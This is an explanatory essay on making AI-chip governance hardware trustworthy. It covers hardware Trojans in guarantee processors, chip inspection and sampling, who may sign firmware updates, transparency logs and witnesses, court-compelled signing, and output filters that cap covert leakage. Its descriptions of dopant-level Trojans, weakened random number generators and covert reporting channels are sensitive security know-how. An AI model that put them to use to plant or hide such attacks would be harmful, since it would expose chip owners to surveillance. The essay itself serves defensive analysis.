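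Putting the wrong dopant in a chip's transistors can change what the chip computes. The simplest example is an inverter, which outputs 1 when its input is 0 and 0 when its input is 1. It contains one transistor that can connect the output to the power supply and another that can connect it to ground. The wrong dopant in the first transistor connects the output permanently to the supply, and the wrong dopant in part of the second cuts the output off from ground. The inverter then outputs 1 whatever its input. The wires and transistors keep their shapes, so photographs of the chip still match the plans.

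Becker and colleagues applied this to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator produces each 128-bit number r by encrypting a secret counter c with a secret key K:

r = AES_K(c).

An attacker can use doping to fix many of the bits of K and c at known values, leaving only n unpredictable bits. If n is 32, there are about 4.3 billion possible values of r, and a computer making a billion guesses a second would try them all in about four seconds. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and a standard set of statistical tests. If an owner used it to make encryption keys, their traffic would look normal, but the attacker could read it.

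Becker and colleagues knew of no reported hardware Trojan in real use when they wrote, but a careful one would be hard to find. Factory tests look for accidental faults and can easily miss a change designed to evade detection. Comparing a chip's power draw with that of a known good chip typically reveals only Trojans larger than about a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and a ten-thousandth of that is 8 million. This method would work better on a small guarantee processor.

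Trojans can also escape a microscope without any change to the doping. Designers build chips from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as logic gates. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) compared electron microscope images of cells from four manufacturing processes. In the newest, a 28-nanometre process, five pairs of cells had identical patterns of visible connections but did different things. Most of the closest matches were a cell and its logical opposite.

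They then altered the layout of Ibex, an open processor core that OpenTitan also uses. In the 28-nanometre version, they only had to swap two cells to make the check on a program's privileges always pass. Any program could then read secret keys or bypass secure boot. They tested the altered design in simulation and didn't manufacture it.

Designers can solve this problem by leaving out the confusable cells. An attacker could still insert one, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Leaving out nine types of cell made the 28-nanometre design only 0.013 per cent larger and increased its power use by 0.022 per cent. However, Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look even more alike in newer processes, and leading AI chips are made with much newer processes than the 28-nanometre one.

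There is a good case for making the guarantee processor a separate chip, built with an older process that is easier to inspect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also favours separate verification hardware, because if the same chip both runs and checks AI work, fixing a security weakness could mean delaying or replacing the whole AI chip.

### Opening a sample of chips

The standard way to compare a chip with its plans is to strip it down layer by layer and photograph it with an electron microscope. Puschner and colleagues tested this method in a study that IACR (2022) announced. A "red team" made small changes to the layouts of four chips, and a "blue team" compared microscope images with the original plans. Dorschel and colleagues report that all the changes the blue team missed were in the 28-nanometre chip. Their own method missed no changes in the same images, though it raised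 more false alarms on one of the older chips.

Inspection destroys the chip, so an owner can check only a sample. Suppose somebody has altered 1 per cent of a large batch. The chance of finding at least one altered chip among 300 chosen at random is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent.

An attacker targeting one owner might need to alter only one chip. If there is one altered chip in a batch of 10,000, the chance of finding it in a sample of 300 is

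300 ÷ 10,000 = 3 per cent.

To raise this to 95 per cent, the owner would have to destroy 9,500 of the 10,000 chips.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they open. If they recognise only half, the 95 per cent falls to 78 per cent. If they can't see the change at all, a bigger sample doesn't help. Changes to doping are close to invisible. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), advanced imaging can detect them in theory, but this is extremely difficult on a large modern chip. Good images of the contact layer, just above the transistors, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

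Factories print chips using templates called masks. A change to a mask appears in every chip made with it, so opening one of those chips could reveal the change. An attacker who wants to alter only a few chips needs a separate set of masks or has to swap in altered chips later. Any inspection done at the factory would miss chips swapped during delivery.

Random allocation makes it much harder to target one owner. Flashbots' *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* suggests registering every chip in a batch, using a public source of randomness to choose which ones to test, and assigning the rest to buyers at random. If an owner buys 100 chips out of 10,000, an attacker who alters one chip has about a 1 per cent chance of getting it to that owner. To have a 95 per cent chance, the attacker would need to alter about 300 chips, and a random sample of 300 would miss them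 all only about once in 10,000 tries.

A public procedure also helps convince an authority, which might suspect that an owner who tested spare chips privately was colluding with the maker. But the Flashbots workshop left some practical problems unsolved. A tester who claims to have found a Trojan may have destroyed the chip that would prove it, and a lazy tester could report that everything was fine without looking. The workshop's suggestions include testing in public, like a vote recount, and slipping in deliberately altered chips to see whether testers notice.

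### Looking through the back of a chip

An owner who tests a chip destructively can't use it afterwards. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a way to look inside a working chip on its circuit board. Silicon blocks visible light but lets through infrared at wavelengths above about 1,000 nanometres, some of which ordinary camera sensors can detect. Huang removed the infrared filter from a digital camera and shone infrared light at the back of a chip. The light passed through the silicon and bounced off the lowest layer of wiring. This works only if the packaging leaves the back of the chip exposed, as several common types do.

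The images can show blocks of memory and other large structures but not individual logic gates. Each pixel covers one to two micrometres, while a gate made with a 28-nanometre process is about 0.8 micrometres tall. The images also can't show changes to doping. Some X-ray machines can image individual transistors without destroying the chip, but they need a particle accelerator the size of a building, and somebody could tamper with the chip on its way there or back.

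Huang proposes combining infrared images with self-tests. A Trojan needs extra circuits to fake the right answers to a self-test. If the test mixes in enough of the chip's internal state, those circuits must be large enough to show up in the images. He estimates that a few bits of state would suffice for a 28-nanometre chip.

bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) works out what this means for hidden memory. Without an inspection, an attacker could hide several kilobytes of memory that appeared only after a secret sequence of commands. An infrared image would reveal a block that size. Someone with special access at the factory might still be able to add one extra row to an existing block, which limits the hidden memory to a few dozen bytes. That is a big improvement, but it is still enough for a copy of a 32-byte encryption key. The attacker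 would also need to hide the circuits that used the copy.

### Relying less on any one chip

Petrie and Aarne suggest running some or all of the guarantee processor's logic on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of general-purpose blocks whose connections the buyer sets. Its regular structure may make physical changes easier to spot. Kumari (2014) explains in *nasty attack vector to consider* that the maker also can't easily predict which block will handle a secret key. This makes it hard to know where to put a Trojan, and the owner can make it harder still by switching between equivalent arrangements of the logic.

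FPGAs are expensive, though. Huang's earlier security device, Precursor, let owners compile the processor themselves and load it onto an FPGA, but the device costs about $600. According to Crowd Supply, a basic board with the Baochip-1x costs about $9. Thompson's argument also applies to FPGAs, because the software that arranges the blocks could be corrupt.

Another option is to buy guarantee processors from several makers, give them all the same instructions and compare their outputs. Petrie and Aarne propose using three processors and going with the majority. This would stop one faulty processor from issuing a false certificate. For an owner worried about surveillance, it would be safer to release a message only if all three agree. Suppose each processor independently has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised. The chance that at least two are compromised is

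3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 per cent,

while the chance that all three are is 0.1 per cent. The drawback of requiring unanimity is that one bad processor could block every message and perhaps stop the AI chip from working.

Voting protects only messages that pass through the comparison, and a compromised processor might still leak data through its power draw. The processors' makers also have to be independent, which is hard to ensure if they use the same factory. Voting can't detect malicious firmware, because all three processors would run it and produce the same output.

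*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) explores a different approach, in which a fast chip from an untrusted factory produces a mathematical proof that each result is correct, and a slower, trusted chip checks the proof. The trusted chip can therefore detect wrong results, but a valid proof doesn't show whether the fast chip leaked the owner's data.

All of these methods have gaps. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Oxford, covers threats from design through to manufacturing and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of defence, with the strongest checks reserved for the chips where an attack would do the most damage. A guarantee processor with access to an AI developer's models would surely be one of these. The survey also proposes neutral organisations to carry out the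 checks, and ways for factories to share evidence without revealing trade secrets. An owner would then have to trust these organisations, but that is probably easier than trusting the maker alone.

### The problem with a sealed box

A secure enclosure prevents owners from making many of these checks. It may disable the chip when someone opens it, whether that person is looking for a hidden sensor or trying to cheat on a treaty. Huang points out that in the usual approach to trusted hardware, vendors don't trust users with keys and prioritize preventing tampering over allowing inspection. His infrared method is for users who want to hold their own keys, which he acknowledges is an increasingly minority position.

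Petrie and Aarne would prefer an enclosure that nobody can open once it is closed. They suggest including spare AI chips so that a few failures wouldn't require a repair. They note that little public information exists about the best-protected enclosures now on sale, because hardware security often relies on secrecy. An owner may therefore be unable to open the enclosure or read how it works.

One answer is to inspect devices before sealing them. Combining Petrie and Aarne's proposal to scan randomly selected chips with the Flashbots lottery gives a procedure like this:

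1. The maker delivers a batch of finished but unsealed devices to a site that the owner and the authority both guard.
2. The two sides jointly generate a random number, so that neither can control it, and use it to choose a sample.
3. Laboratories chosen by each side take the sampled devices apart and compare them with the published design.
4. Both sides watch as workers seal the remaining devices, and each side adds its own tamper-evident seals.
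5. Another joint random number decides which devices go to which buyer.

The owner needs its own seals to check that nobody opened the device on its way to the data centre. To catch later changes, the two sides could occasionally choose a few devices already in use, erase their data and take them apart too. This would destroy some working devices, and even a large sample could miss a single altered one.

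A less drastic enclosure would also help. Petrie and Aarne think that if the device only verifies claims and doesn't enforce rules, an enclosure that reveals tampering without destroying anything is enough. The owner could then open it with the authority's inspectors present, look inside and reseal it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this kind of protection to nuclear safeguards, which aim to make sure cheating leaves evidence.

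Alternatively, each side could supply some of the parts. Petrie and Aarne note that different parties may need to make the guarantee processor and the enclosure. A stronger version would put two guarantee processors in the enclosure, one from each side, and release a certificate only if both produced the same text. Each would sign the text using a scheme that allows only one valid signature per text. The authority's processor couldn't add a hidden message without causing a mismatch or an invalid signature, and the owner's processor couldn't approve a false certificate by itself. The circuit that compares the texts would have to be simple enough for both sides to check.

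The authority's processor would still be inside a box the owner couldn't open, and it might leak information through the power supply or by radio. The owner can reduce this risk by supplying the parts outside the box, such as power filters, shielding and the equipment that handles outgoing data. Cankaya and colleagues apply the same principle to their network gateway. These outer defences offer some protection even if every inspection has missed a Trojan.

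## Who should decide which firmware the device accepts?

Inspecting a device protects its owner only until the next firmware update, so the owner also needs to know whose approval an update requires.

*Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* (Palmer, Visegrady and Osborne, 2018) calls whoever controls which firmware a device accepts the "firmware owner". The firmware owner may not have bought the device or even possess it. On servers with secure boot, it is typically the manufacturer. For a flexHEG, Petrie and colleagues say the power to update the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states.

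An authority that wants to install surveillance code would need different things under different arrangements:

| Who must approve an update | What the authority needs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | The maker's signature | The maker |
| Any four of five named signers | Four signatures | Any two signers |
| Any four of five signers, plus the owner | Four signatures and the owner's | Any two signers, or the owner |
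| The owner | The owner's signature | The owner |

### The maker's signature alone

Makers usually set up secure boot by burning a hash of a public key into fuses in the chip, according to *How secure boot and trusted boot can be owner-controlled*. Only the maker can then issue firmware that the chip will run.

An authority could persuade or order the maker to sign the authority's code, or steal the maker's private key. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, adds that an attacker could get an employee to insert a back door. To show the danger of stolen or forged credentials, *Contour* (2017) cites Flame, malware discovered in 2012 that was signed with a rogue Microsoft certificate and posed as a routine Microsoft update.

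An attacker may also have more than one key to steal. Palmer and colleagues say that firmware owners more commonly sign other parties' keys, and those parties then sign the firmware. Because fuses can be burned only once, a maker that loses control of its main key may have to replace every device that trusts that key.

### Four signatures out of five

Under k-of-n approval, a device accepts an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. Petrie and Aarne give a short routine for checking this. Suppose n is 5, k is 4 and the signers are A, B, C, D and E. An update arrives with two signatures from A and one each from B, C, D and an outsider, X. The routine works as follows:

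1. It computes a hash of the firmware file.
2. It checks A's first signature against the hash and A's public key, and counts one valid signer.
3. It skips A's second signature, because each signer counts only once.
4. It counts B and skips X, who isn't on the list.
5. It counts C and D, which makes four, and accepts the update.

If D had signed a different file, the count would have stopped at three and the device would have rejected the update.

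Any of the five possible groups of four can push an update through, as can all five signers together. The number of signers needed to block one is

n − k + 1 = 5 − 4 + 1 = 2.

One signer alone can do neither. (*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers states as signers, says a state needs n − k votes to block an update, but this is one too few.)

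A higher k makes surveillance code harder to install, but it also makes security fixes easier to block. If each signer independently has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to an authority, the chance that at least four do is

5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.05 per cent.

If each signer also has a 10 per cent chance of failing to sign an urgent fix, there is about an 8 per cent chance that at least two will fail and block it. The figure for surveillance is probably too low, because signers can collude or face the same pressure. Phala, a company that runs confidential cloud services, lists collusion among signers as a risk in its documentation.

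An owner with one of the five places would have no veto, because the other four could still approve an update. Major states would face the same problem, so *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects them to insist on vetoes. In its basic design, a small group of states or blocs must all sign an update. Rival governments would probably block firmware that sent data to one of them. But they might approve firmware that let each government watch the companies on its own territory, and those companies would have no vote.

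Petrie and Aarne's routine is a sketch, and it checks only signatures. It doesn't check whether the firmware is older than the current version, whether anyone has published it, or whether the owner has agreed to it. Other parts of a device could add these checks, and Petrie and Aarne discuss rollback protection separately, but k-of-n approval alone doesn't guarantee these checks.

The list of signers and the value of k can also be changed. Petrie and Aarne say an update could alter how the device accepts later updates. Four signers could therefore approve a version that sets k to 1, after which any one of them could install any firmware. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for a whole-system update than for changing a parameter within a set range. To protect the owner, changes to the approval rule should require the most signatures.

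### Adding the owner's consent

A device could require the owner's signature as well as the other four. An authority would then have to trick the owner into signing, steal the owner's key or find a flaw in the check. The boot specification for Caliptra, the open root of trust for data-centre chips, already includes a register for a hash of the owner's public key, according to the CHIPS Alliance.

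The owner should keep the signing key away from the device, so that firmware already running there can't sign its own replacement. *How secure boot and trusted boot can be owner-controlled* describes another way to involve the owner, using a simple circuit. When the device starts, it runs a small program from a protected area of memory. This program can display the fingerprint of any proposed replacement for itself, for a person to approve. Before starting the rest of the firmware, it sets a latch that makes the protected area read-only until the next restart. Malicious code that arrives later can't change the program without restarting the device, and a restart runs the program first. The circuit doesn't protect against someone who can reach the electronics, so an AI chip would need the circuit inside the enclosure.

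The same article suggests a way to keep old records from new firmware. The chip combines a secret fused into it with a hash of the start-up code to make an encryption key:

key = KDF(fused secret, hash of start-up code),

where KDF is a function that turns these inputs into a key. Changing the code changes the key, so a new version can't read what the old version stored unless the old version hands it over. This could protect the months of logs that a guarantee processor might hold, provided the hash covered all the firmware that could read them. The article's author knew of no chip with built-in boot code that worked this way.

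Requiring the owner's consent makes secret installation much harder, but it gives little protection if the owner can't tell what the update does. The owner needs the source code and enough time to have someone examine it.

### Full owner control

OpenTitan, another open root of trust, lets its owner decide which firmware it runs. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the first commercial Chromebooks containing it had gone on sale. The project calls whoever may sign a chip's firmware the "Silicon Owner". OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* explains how a buyer takes over this role:

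1. The seller erases any secrets and sends the chip a signed "unlock" command. It contains a random number specific to that chip and that period of ownership, so nobody can reuse the command later.
2. The buyer creates three pairs of keys, for signing firmware, unlocking the chip in future and endorsing the next owner.
3. The seller signs the buyer's public keys. The maker, or "Silicon Creator", can do this instead.
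4. The chip restarts and checks the endorsement. It erases the seller's code and data, generates a new secret for the buyer's identity and stores the buyer's keys.
5. The chip tries to run the buyer's firmware. If the signature is valid, it disables the seller's keys and locks itself to the buyer.

The maker can endorse a new owner, but it can't unlock a chip that already belongs to someone. A government that seized the maker's keys therefore couldn't use the transfer procedure to take over chips already in use. Owners can also replace their own keys, and OpenTitan has a state for this in which the chip accepts new settings only from its current owner.

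The maker still has some power over the chip. An intermediate layer of code called ROM_EXT carries out the ownership transfer and checks the owner's signature on firmware, and OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* says that the maker can update this layer by signing a new version. If the maker could also get that version onto an owner's chip, it might be able to remove the check. The Silicon Owner may not be the person who bought the computer, since one option is to fix a single owner at the factory and disable transfers.

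An authority couldn't rely on an AI chip with full owner control to enforce a limit, since the owner could install firmware that lacks the limit. It might still rely on the chip for verification. If code below the owner's firmware signs the attestations, the owner can change the firmware but can't falsely attest that it is unchanged. The authority could then ignore certificates from any version it hadn't approved. This is more useful to the authority than Schoen's owner override, which would have let owners forge attestations.

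### Voluntary and forced updates

An owner's right to refuse an update depends on whether the chip will keep working without it. In the simplest arrangement Petrie and Aarne describe, the signers publish an update and owners install it if and when they choose. That arrangement is enough for a device that only verifies claims, because each attestation shows which firmware version produced it.

A device that enforces changing rules needs a way to make owners update. Petrie and Aarne suggest using licences that specify a minimum firmware version. Suppose a chip is running version 12 on a licence for 10^15 clock cycles, the figure in Petrie's example. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, the licence lasts just under a week. The next licence specifies version 13 or later, so the chip won't start work again until the owner updates it. The owner can't avoid the update by keeping the chip offline, because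 the chip still needs new licences.

The chip could still require the owner's signature on version 13, so nobody could install it secretly. But an owner who refused would lose the use of a very expensive machine. Consent would be more meaningful if a chip without a current licence could still do a limited amount of work.

An authority could also use licences to target one particular owner. In Petrie's design, each licence names a single chip, so the authority could require one company to run version 13 while letting everyone else stay on version 12. To prevent this, the minimum version should be public and the same for every chip of a given type.

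*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that each firmware version expire after perhaps three months unless a majority of the signers extend it. Without this option, one state could shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign anything. Extensions would also let owners keep firmware they trust while the signers argue about its replacement.

However, some signers might agree to a stricter version in public and secretly extend the old one for their own data centres. One suggested remedy is to keep each signing key in a device that numbers every signature. If all signatures had to be public, this would help owners too, because a missing number would suggest a secret signature.

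### The two effects of rollback protection

Suppose version 8 of the firmware has a flaw that exposes memory and version 9 fixes it. A chip with its rollback counter at 7 will still accept version 8 after version 9 comes out, because version 8 has valid signatures. A spy with access to the chip could install version 8 and use the flaw to read the owner's data. Raising the counter to 9 prevents this.

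It also prevents a return to version 7, so if somebody later finds surveillance code in version 9, the owner will have to wait for version 10. The signers could reissue version 7's code as version 10, but the owner would be depending on the same signers who approved version 9.

Raising the counter some time after installation could soften this. Petrie already treats installing the firmware and raising the counter as separate steps, with the owner raising the counter and the chip attesting that it has happened. An owner could perhaps try a new version for 60 days before the change became permanent. The authority would object that an owner could attest to the new version, switch back and break the new rules. A chip that only verifies could allow the switch but record it in its next attestation. A chip that enforces rules probably couldn't allow it unless the old version had no known flaws and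 the rules hadn't changed.

### Publishing every version

A transparency log is a public record of firmware versions that people can add to, but nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. It usually stores a hash of each version. The log's software hashes these in pairs, then does the same with the results until a single root hash remains, so changing any entry would change the root. To prove that the log contains a version, the operator supplies only the other hashes needed to recalculate the root. That takes three hashes for a log with eight entries and 20 for one with a million.

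The best-known working example is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. In this case the phone's user is the one who needs protection, and Apple runs the servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. Apple adds the hashes of a new server release to the log.
2. Each server signs an attestation of the software it is running.
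3. The user's phone checks the attestation and confirms that the log contains that release.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that pass these checks can read it.
5. Outside researchers download the release, compare it with the log and look for anything that breaks Apple's privacy promises.

Apple also makes it hard to send a particular person's request to a compromised server. A relay run by an outside company hides the phone's network address, and the part of the request that Apple's routing system can read doesn't identify the user.

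An AI chip already holds the owner's data, so it would have to check the log before installing an update. *Contour* gives another reason to check first: malicious software can disable whatever would have reported it.

Suppose an authority wants to install a special version on the chips of one Malaysian cloud company. The chips will reject it unless it has a log entry, and that entry lets anyone see that a version exists that other owners never received. Princeton CITP's *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency* considers whether the choice of version number could hide it. If the special version shares the public one's number, there will be two different files with the same number. If it has its own number, people will ask why so few devices have it.

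The authority could instead get the log's operator to show the company's chips a false copy of the log. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) says that detecting this requires people other than the operator, such as independent witnesses or readers who compare what they have seen. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* explains that witnesses check that each new root only adds to the previous log, then countersign it. If a chip requires signatures from five of seven witnesses, two conflicting logs need ten signatures between them, so at least three witnesses must have signed both. Stolen witness keys are still a problem, because witnesses don't keep a history of what they have signed.

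A log doesn't prevent anyone from releasing harmful firmware to everybody. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small model of the checks in Apple's Private Cloud Compute and ran two programs on it. Both processed 27 photographs, passed the attestation and log checks, and returned identical images. But one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data per photograph, enough to reconstruct the 64 × 64-pixel input almost perfectly. The experiment didn't use Apple's servers and isn't evidence that Apple does this. The two programs had different hashes, so an observer could have seen that they differed, but would have had to examine the code to learn which one kept the data.

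Private Cloud Compute also leaves the choice of software to one company. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2026, describes extending the system to Google's data centres. The extended system requires roots of trust from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data, but Apple's devices will trust only software that Apple has approved. Publishing the software makes it risky for Apple to misuse this power, but no one else has to sign it.

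### Time to check the code

Owners benefit from a log only if somebody examines each new version before it runs. A chip could therefore refuse any version that had been public for less than, say, 30 days. It wouldn't need a reliable clock of its own if the witnesses dated their signatures, because it could require a signed log root dated at least 30 days after the version appeared.

The waiting period should start when outsiders can get the code. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if the relevant updates come out first. Until then, the log may contain the hash of a program that no outsider has seen.

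If the firmware has a reproducible build, outsiders could use the wait to rebuild it and compare their copy with the released one. F-Droid, a catalogue of Android apps, does this for apps that their developers mark as reproducible. If the copies don't match, it doesn't publish the app, according to *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026). *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system in which users' devices release data only under keys from logged software, which anybody can rebuild from its public source. Apple, by contrast, publishes every release of Private Cloud Compute in compiled form but only some of the source, and Husain and Nguyen cite earlier researchers who found that outsiders couldn't match the two through reproducible builds.

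The people who rebuild the firmware could also be signers. If two of the five signers were independent laboratories, the other three would need at least one laboratory's signature to reach four. Each laboratory would sign only after compiling its own copy of the firmware and examining the changes to the code.

When an update fixes a serious flaw, a 30-day wait would leave owners exposed, because publishing the fix shows attackers where the flaw is. The wait would also rule out Dalrymple's idea of issuing new policies every ten minutes. The device could allow a shorter wait if all five signers agreed that an update was urgent. An authority would have a reason to call its surveillance code urgent, so even these updates should go into the log before installation.

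### When a government orders someone to sign

In February 2016 the FBI wanted to unlock an iPhone that had belonged to the employer of one of the San Bernardino shooters. The phone limited passcode guesses, and the FBI sought a way around this. *Reflections on the FBI's Attempt to Dragoon Apple Into Subverting iPhone Security* (Granick, 2016) called it a "forensic bypass". A court ordered Apple to create special software to do this and sign it. The FBI could probably have written the software itself, according to Princeton CITP, but the phone would accept only software signed by Apple.

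Apple fought the order publicly. The FBI then said it might not need Apple's help, as The Society Pages reported. The dispute never settled whether a US court could compel such a signature.

The public learned of this order because the FBI allowed Apple to disclose it, but another order might be secret. Princeton CITP also mentions Lavabit, the email provider Edward Snowden used, from which the US government demanded master encryption keys. A company can keep its signing key in hardware that prevents copying, but a government can still order the company to use that key.

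An ordinary transparency log might not have exposed the special iPhone software. The FBI had the phone and could have kept it offline, where it couldn't compare its copy of the log with anyone else's. Princeton CITP proposes that devices accept only releases signed by independent witnesses, which could include other companies, civil-liberties groups and foreign governments. A cryptographic protocol would combine hundreds or thousands of their signatures into one that a device could check quickly, even offline. Apple could still have obeyed the order, but it couldn't have kept the software secret without the help of many witnesses.

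Putting the firmware's signers in different countries would give more protection. If five signers were in five countries and k was 4, a court in one country could normally compel only one signature. But a company that keeps its key in Switzerland might still obey an American order if it had American executives or depended on American customers. Four allied governments could also compel one signature each. The list therefore needs at least two signers that are unlikely to obey the same group of governments. Those two could also block security fixes, and if the chips need regular updates to keep working, a diplomatic dispute could disable them.

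Witnesses are easier to spread across many countries because they only have to confirm that an update is public, not judge whether it is safe. For an AI chip that verifies claims, a sensible arrangement would have a few signers examine the code, many witnesses make sure everyone can see it, and the owner decide whether to install it. An enforcing chip could use the same signers and witnesses, but its owner would have less freedom to refuse.

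None of this stops a government from passing a law that openly requires a new reporting function. Every signer might comply, and owners would then have to accept the function or stop using their chips, but they would at least know about it.

A government that wanted secrecy could order the maker to hide a subtle flaw in the standard release. The signers might miss it, and the witnesses would still correctly confirm that the release was public. Princeton CITP gives the example of Juniper Networks, whose routers contained a copy of the suspect random number generator that NIST had standardised. An unknown attacker took over the generator's apparent back door by replacing the secret behind it, and the change went unnoticed for years.

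## Can today's design limit what future firmware may do?

Signers can miss a subtle flaw, and a new law can require all of them to approve a function that reports on the owner. An owner would be safer if the device rejected certain updates, no matter who signed them.

### A rule that later rules can't undo

In his specification for flexHEG, Dalrymple wanted updates to be able to "irreversibly restrict the set of potential future policies", so that governments could credibly promise never to use the mechanism for certain purposes.

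Suppose ruleset 5 contains the clause "no ruleset may make the device send anything except a yes-or-no compute certificate". The device copies the clause into a permanent list. When ruleset 6 arrives, the device checks its signatures and also compares it with the list, and rejects it if it would send anything else. Later rulesets can add clauses but can't delete any. If A₅ is the set of rulesets the device would accept after installing ruleset 5, then

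A₅ ⊇ A₆ ⊇ A₇ ⊇ …

so the set can shrink but never grow. Someone who had stolen every signing key still couldn't install a ruleset from outside it.

Existing hardware can do part of this. Coughlin, Cusack and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking the Trust Dependence on Third Party Processes for Reconfigurable Secure Hardware*, built a device that its own maker can't reprogram at will. They used an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip, and gave it control of its own updates:

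1. In a trusted facility, the device generates a key pair for secure boot.
2. It signs its first configuration with the private key and stores that key where nothing outside the device can read it.
3. It permanently records the public key, and from then on it runs only configurations that it has signed itself.
4. When somebody offers an update, the current configuration tests it against a built-in policy and signs it if it passes.

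The update policy might require the maker's signature, the user's PIN or both. Or it might forbid updates altogether, in which case the device can discard its key. Coughlin and colleagues mention the FBI's dispute with Apple as a reason not to leave the key with a company.

But each update to their device brings its own policy, which replaces the old one, so an update that satisfies a signature-and-PIN policy could drop the PIN requirement. The policies they describe also check who approved an update, not what it does. Dalrymple's version needs a list of clauses that updates can't overwrite, and a way to compare a new ruleset's behaviour with that list.

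### Why the flexHEG authors doubted it

By April 2025 Dalrymple and his co-authors had concluded that limiting what future firmware may do was most likely infeasible, at least for early devices. Petrie and colleagues give several reasons. The rules would have to be written in a formal language so that the device could analyse them. Someone would have to define "phoning home", "adding a backdoor" and similar notions precisely in that language. A bottom layer of firmware that nobody can update would have to enforce the definitions, and it would have to be perfect from the start. The language would have to be general enough for rules that nobody has thought of yet, but simple enough for people to work out what counts as a backdoor. Finally, the people with the power to set the rules might not agree to limit that power.

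These problems affect some restrictions much more than others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a rule that future rulesets must not advantage or disadvantage particular states, which is very hard to state precisely. Covert reporting is easier to define because the noninterference condition, which compares what outsiders see for different owner data, already defines it.

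Forced reporting is harder to define. Suppose a rule requires the chip to have a fresh signed licence every month, and the authority issues licences only to owners who have emailed it their training logs. The device only checks a signature, so no analysis of the rule could find the reporting requirement, which exists only in the authority's policy for issuing licences.

Rule-makers' reluctance to limit future updates is a political problem that may be solvable. Petrie and Aarne point out that ruling out some types of update reduces, by design, the ability to enforce new rules later, and a government that expects emergencies may not accept that, though rival governments might. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that limits on future rules could make states more willing to join a system in which the others can outvote them.

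### What a checker can't do

Even with a perfect definition of a leak, the device couldn't reliably detect one in arbitrary code. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No program can determine, for every possible firmware, whether it would ever leak the owner's key. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program P, we could write firmware that runs P without network access and sends out the key when P finishes. This firmware leaks the key if and only if P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that.

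Strictly, the theorem concerns computers with unlimited memory. A real device has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle try them all, but this is practical only for very small circuits because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8,192 possible states.

The theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A quite simple checker can block every leak if it may also reject some harmless firmware. For example, a checker that rejects all firmware would do so. Designers therefore need either a cautious checker that still accepts enough useful firmware, or wiring that makes the firmware's behaviour matter less.

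### A fixed filter on the way out

The wiring approach limits what any firmware can send, so nobody has to examine the firmware. Suppose the guarantee processor can send messages only through a small circuit that has no updatable parts. Every ten minutes the circuit takes one bit from the firmware, writes "yes" or "no" in a fixed certificate, signs it and sends it. The circuit holds the signing key and uses a scheme with only one valid signature per message, so the firmware can't hide anything in the signature. If the firmware supplies no bit in time, the circuit sends "no", because silence would be a third possible message and each ten-minute slot could then carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits instead of one.

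Malicious firmware could then send at most

6 bits an hour × 24 hours = 144 bits a day.

At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in less than two days. The firmware could also use the bits to answer questions. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possibilities, so 20 well-chosen questions can pick out one value among

2^20 = 1,048,576.

If the authority had a list of a million people and wanted to know which one used a particular AI service most heavily, the firmware could send that person's position on the list in 3 hours and 20 minutes.

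A lifetime limit on certificates would help. The circuit could contain a counter that only goes up, and stop sending certificates when the counter reaches the limit. One certificate a month for five years could leak 60 bits, and a thief would still have to guess the other 196 bits of the encryption key, which is infeasible. One a week could leak 260 bits, enough for the whole key. So the limit has to be tight, and the owner has to accept hardware that eventually can't certify anything. Even 60 bits would be enough to identify three names from the list of a million.

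The budget limits how much information gets out, but not what that information is about. A fixed list of questions can limit the subject too, provided the firmware doesn't supply the answers. For example, the firmware can't influence the certificate if the circuit itself counts the chip's operations and compares the total with a threshold. But if the firmware supplies the answer, it can use it to send information unrelated to the question printed on the certificate.

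An owner who has kept records of their own computing can still catch a false answer by checking each certificate before releasing it. The owner then releases only true answers, and a true answer to a fixed question contains nothing they didn't agree to disclose. This suggests choosing questions that owners can answer for themselves.

An authority that later wanted to ask about something besides total compute would need new hardware. The one-bit filter also has to cover every path data can take out of the device. In one flexHEG design, the owner's results pass through the guarantee processor, and terabytes of results can't go through such a filter. Designers could give that path its own fixed encryption circuit, limit the firmware to allowing or blocking the traffic, and connect the far end to equipment the owner controls.

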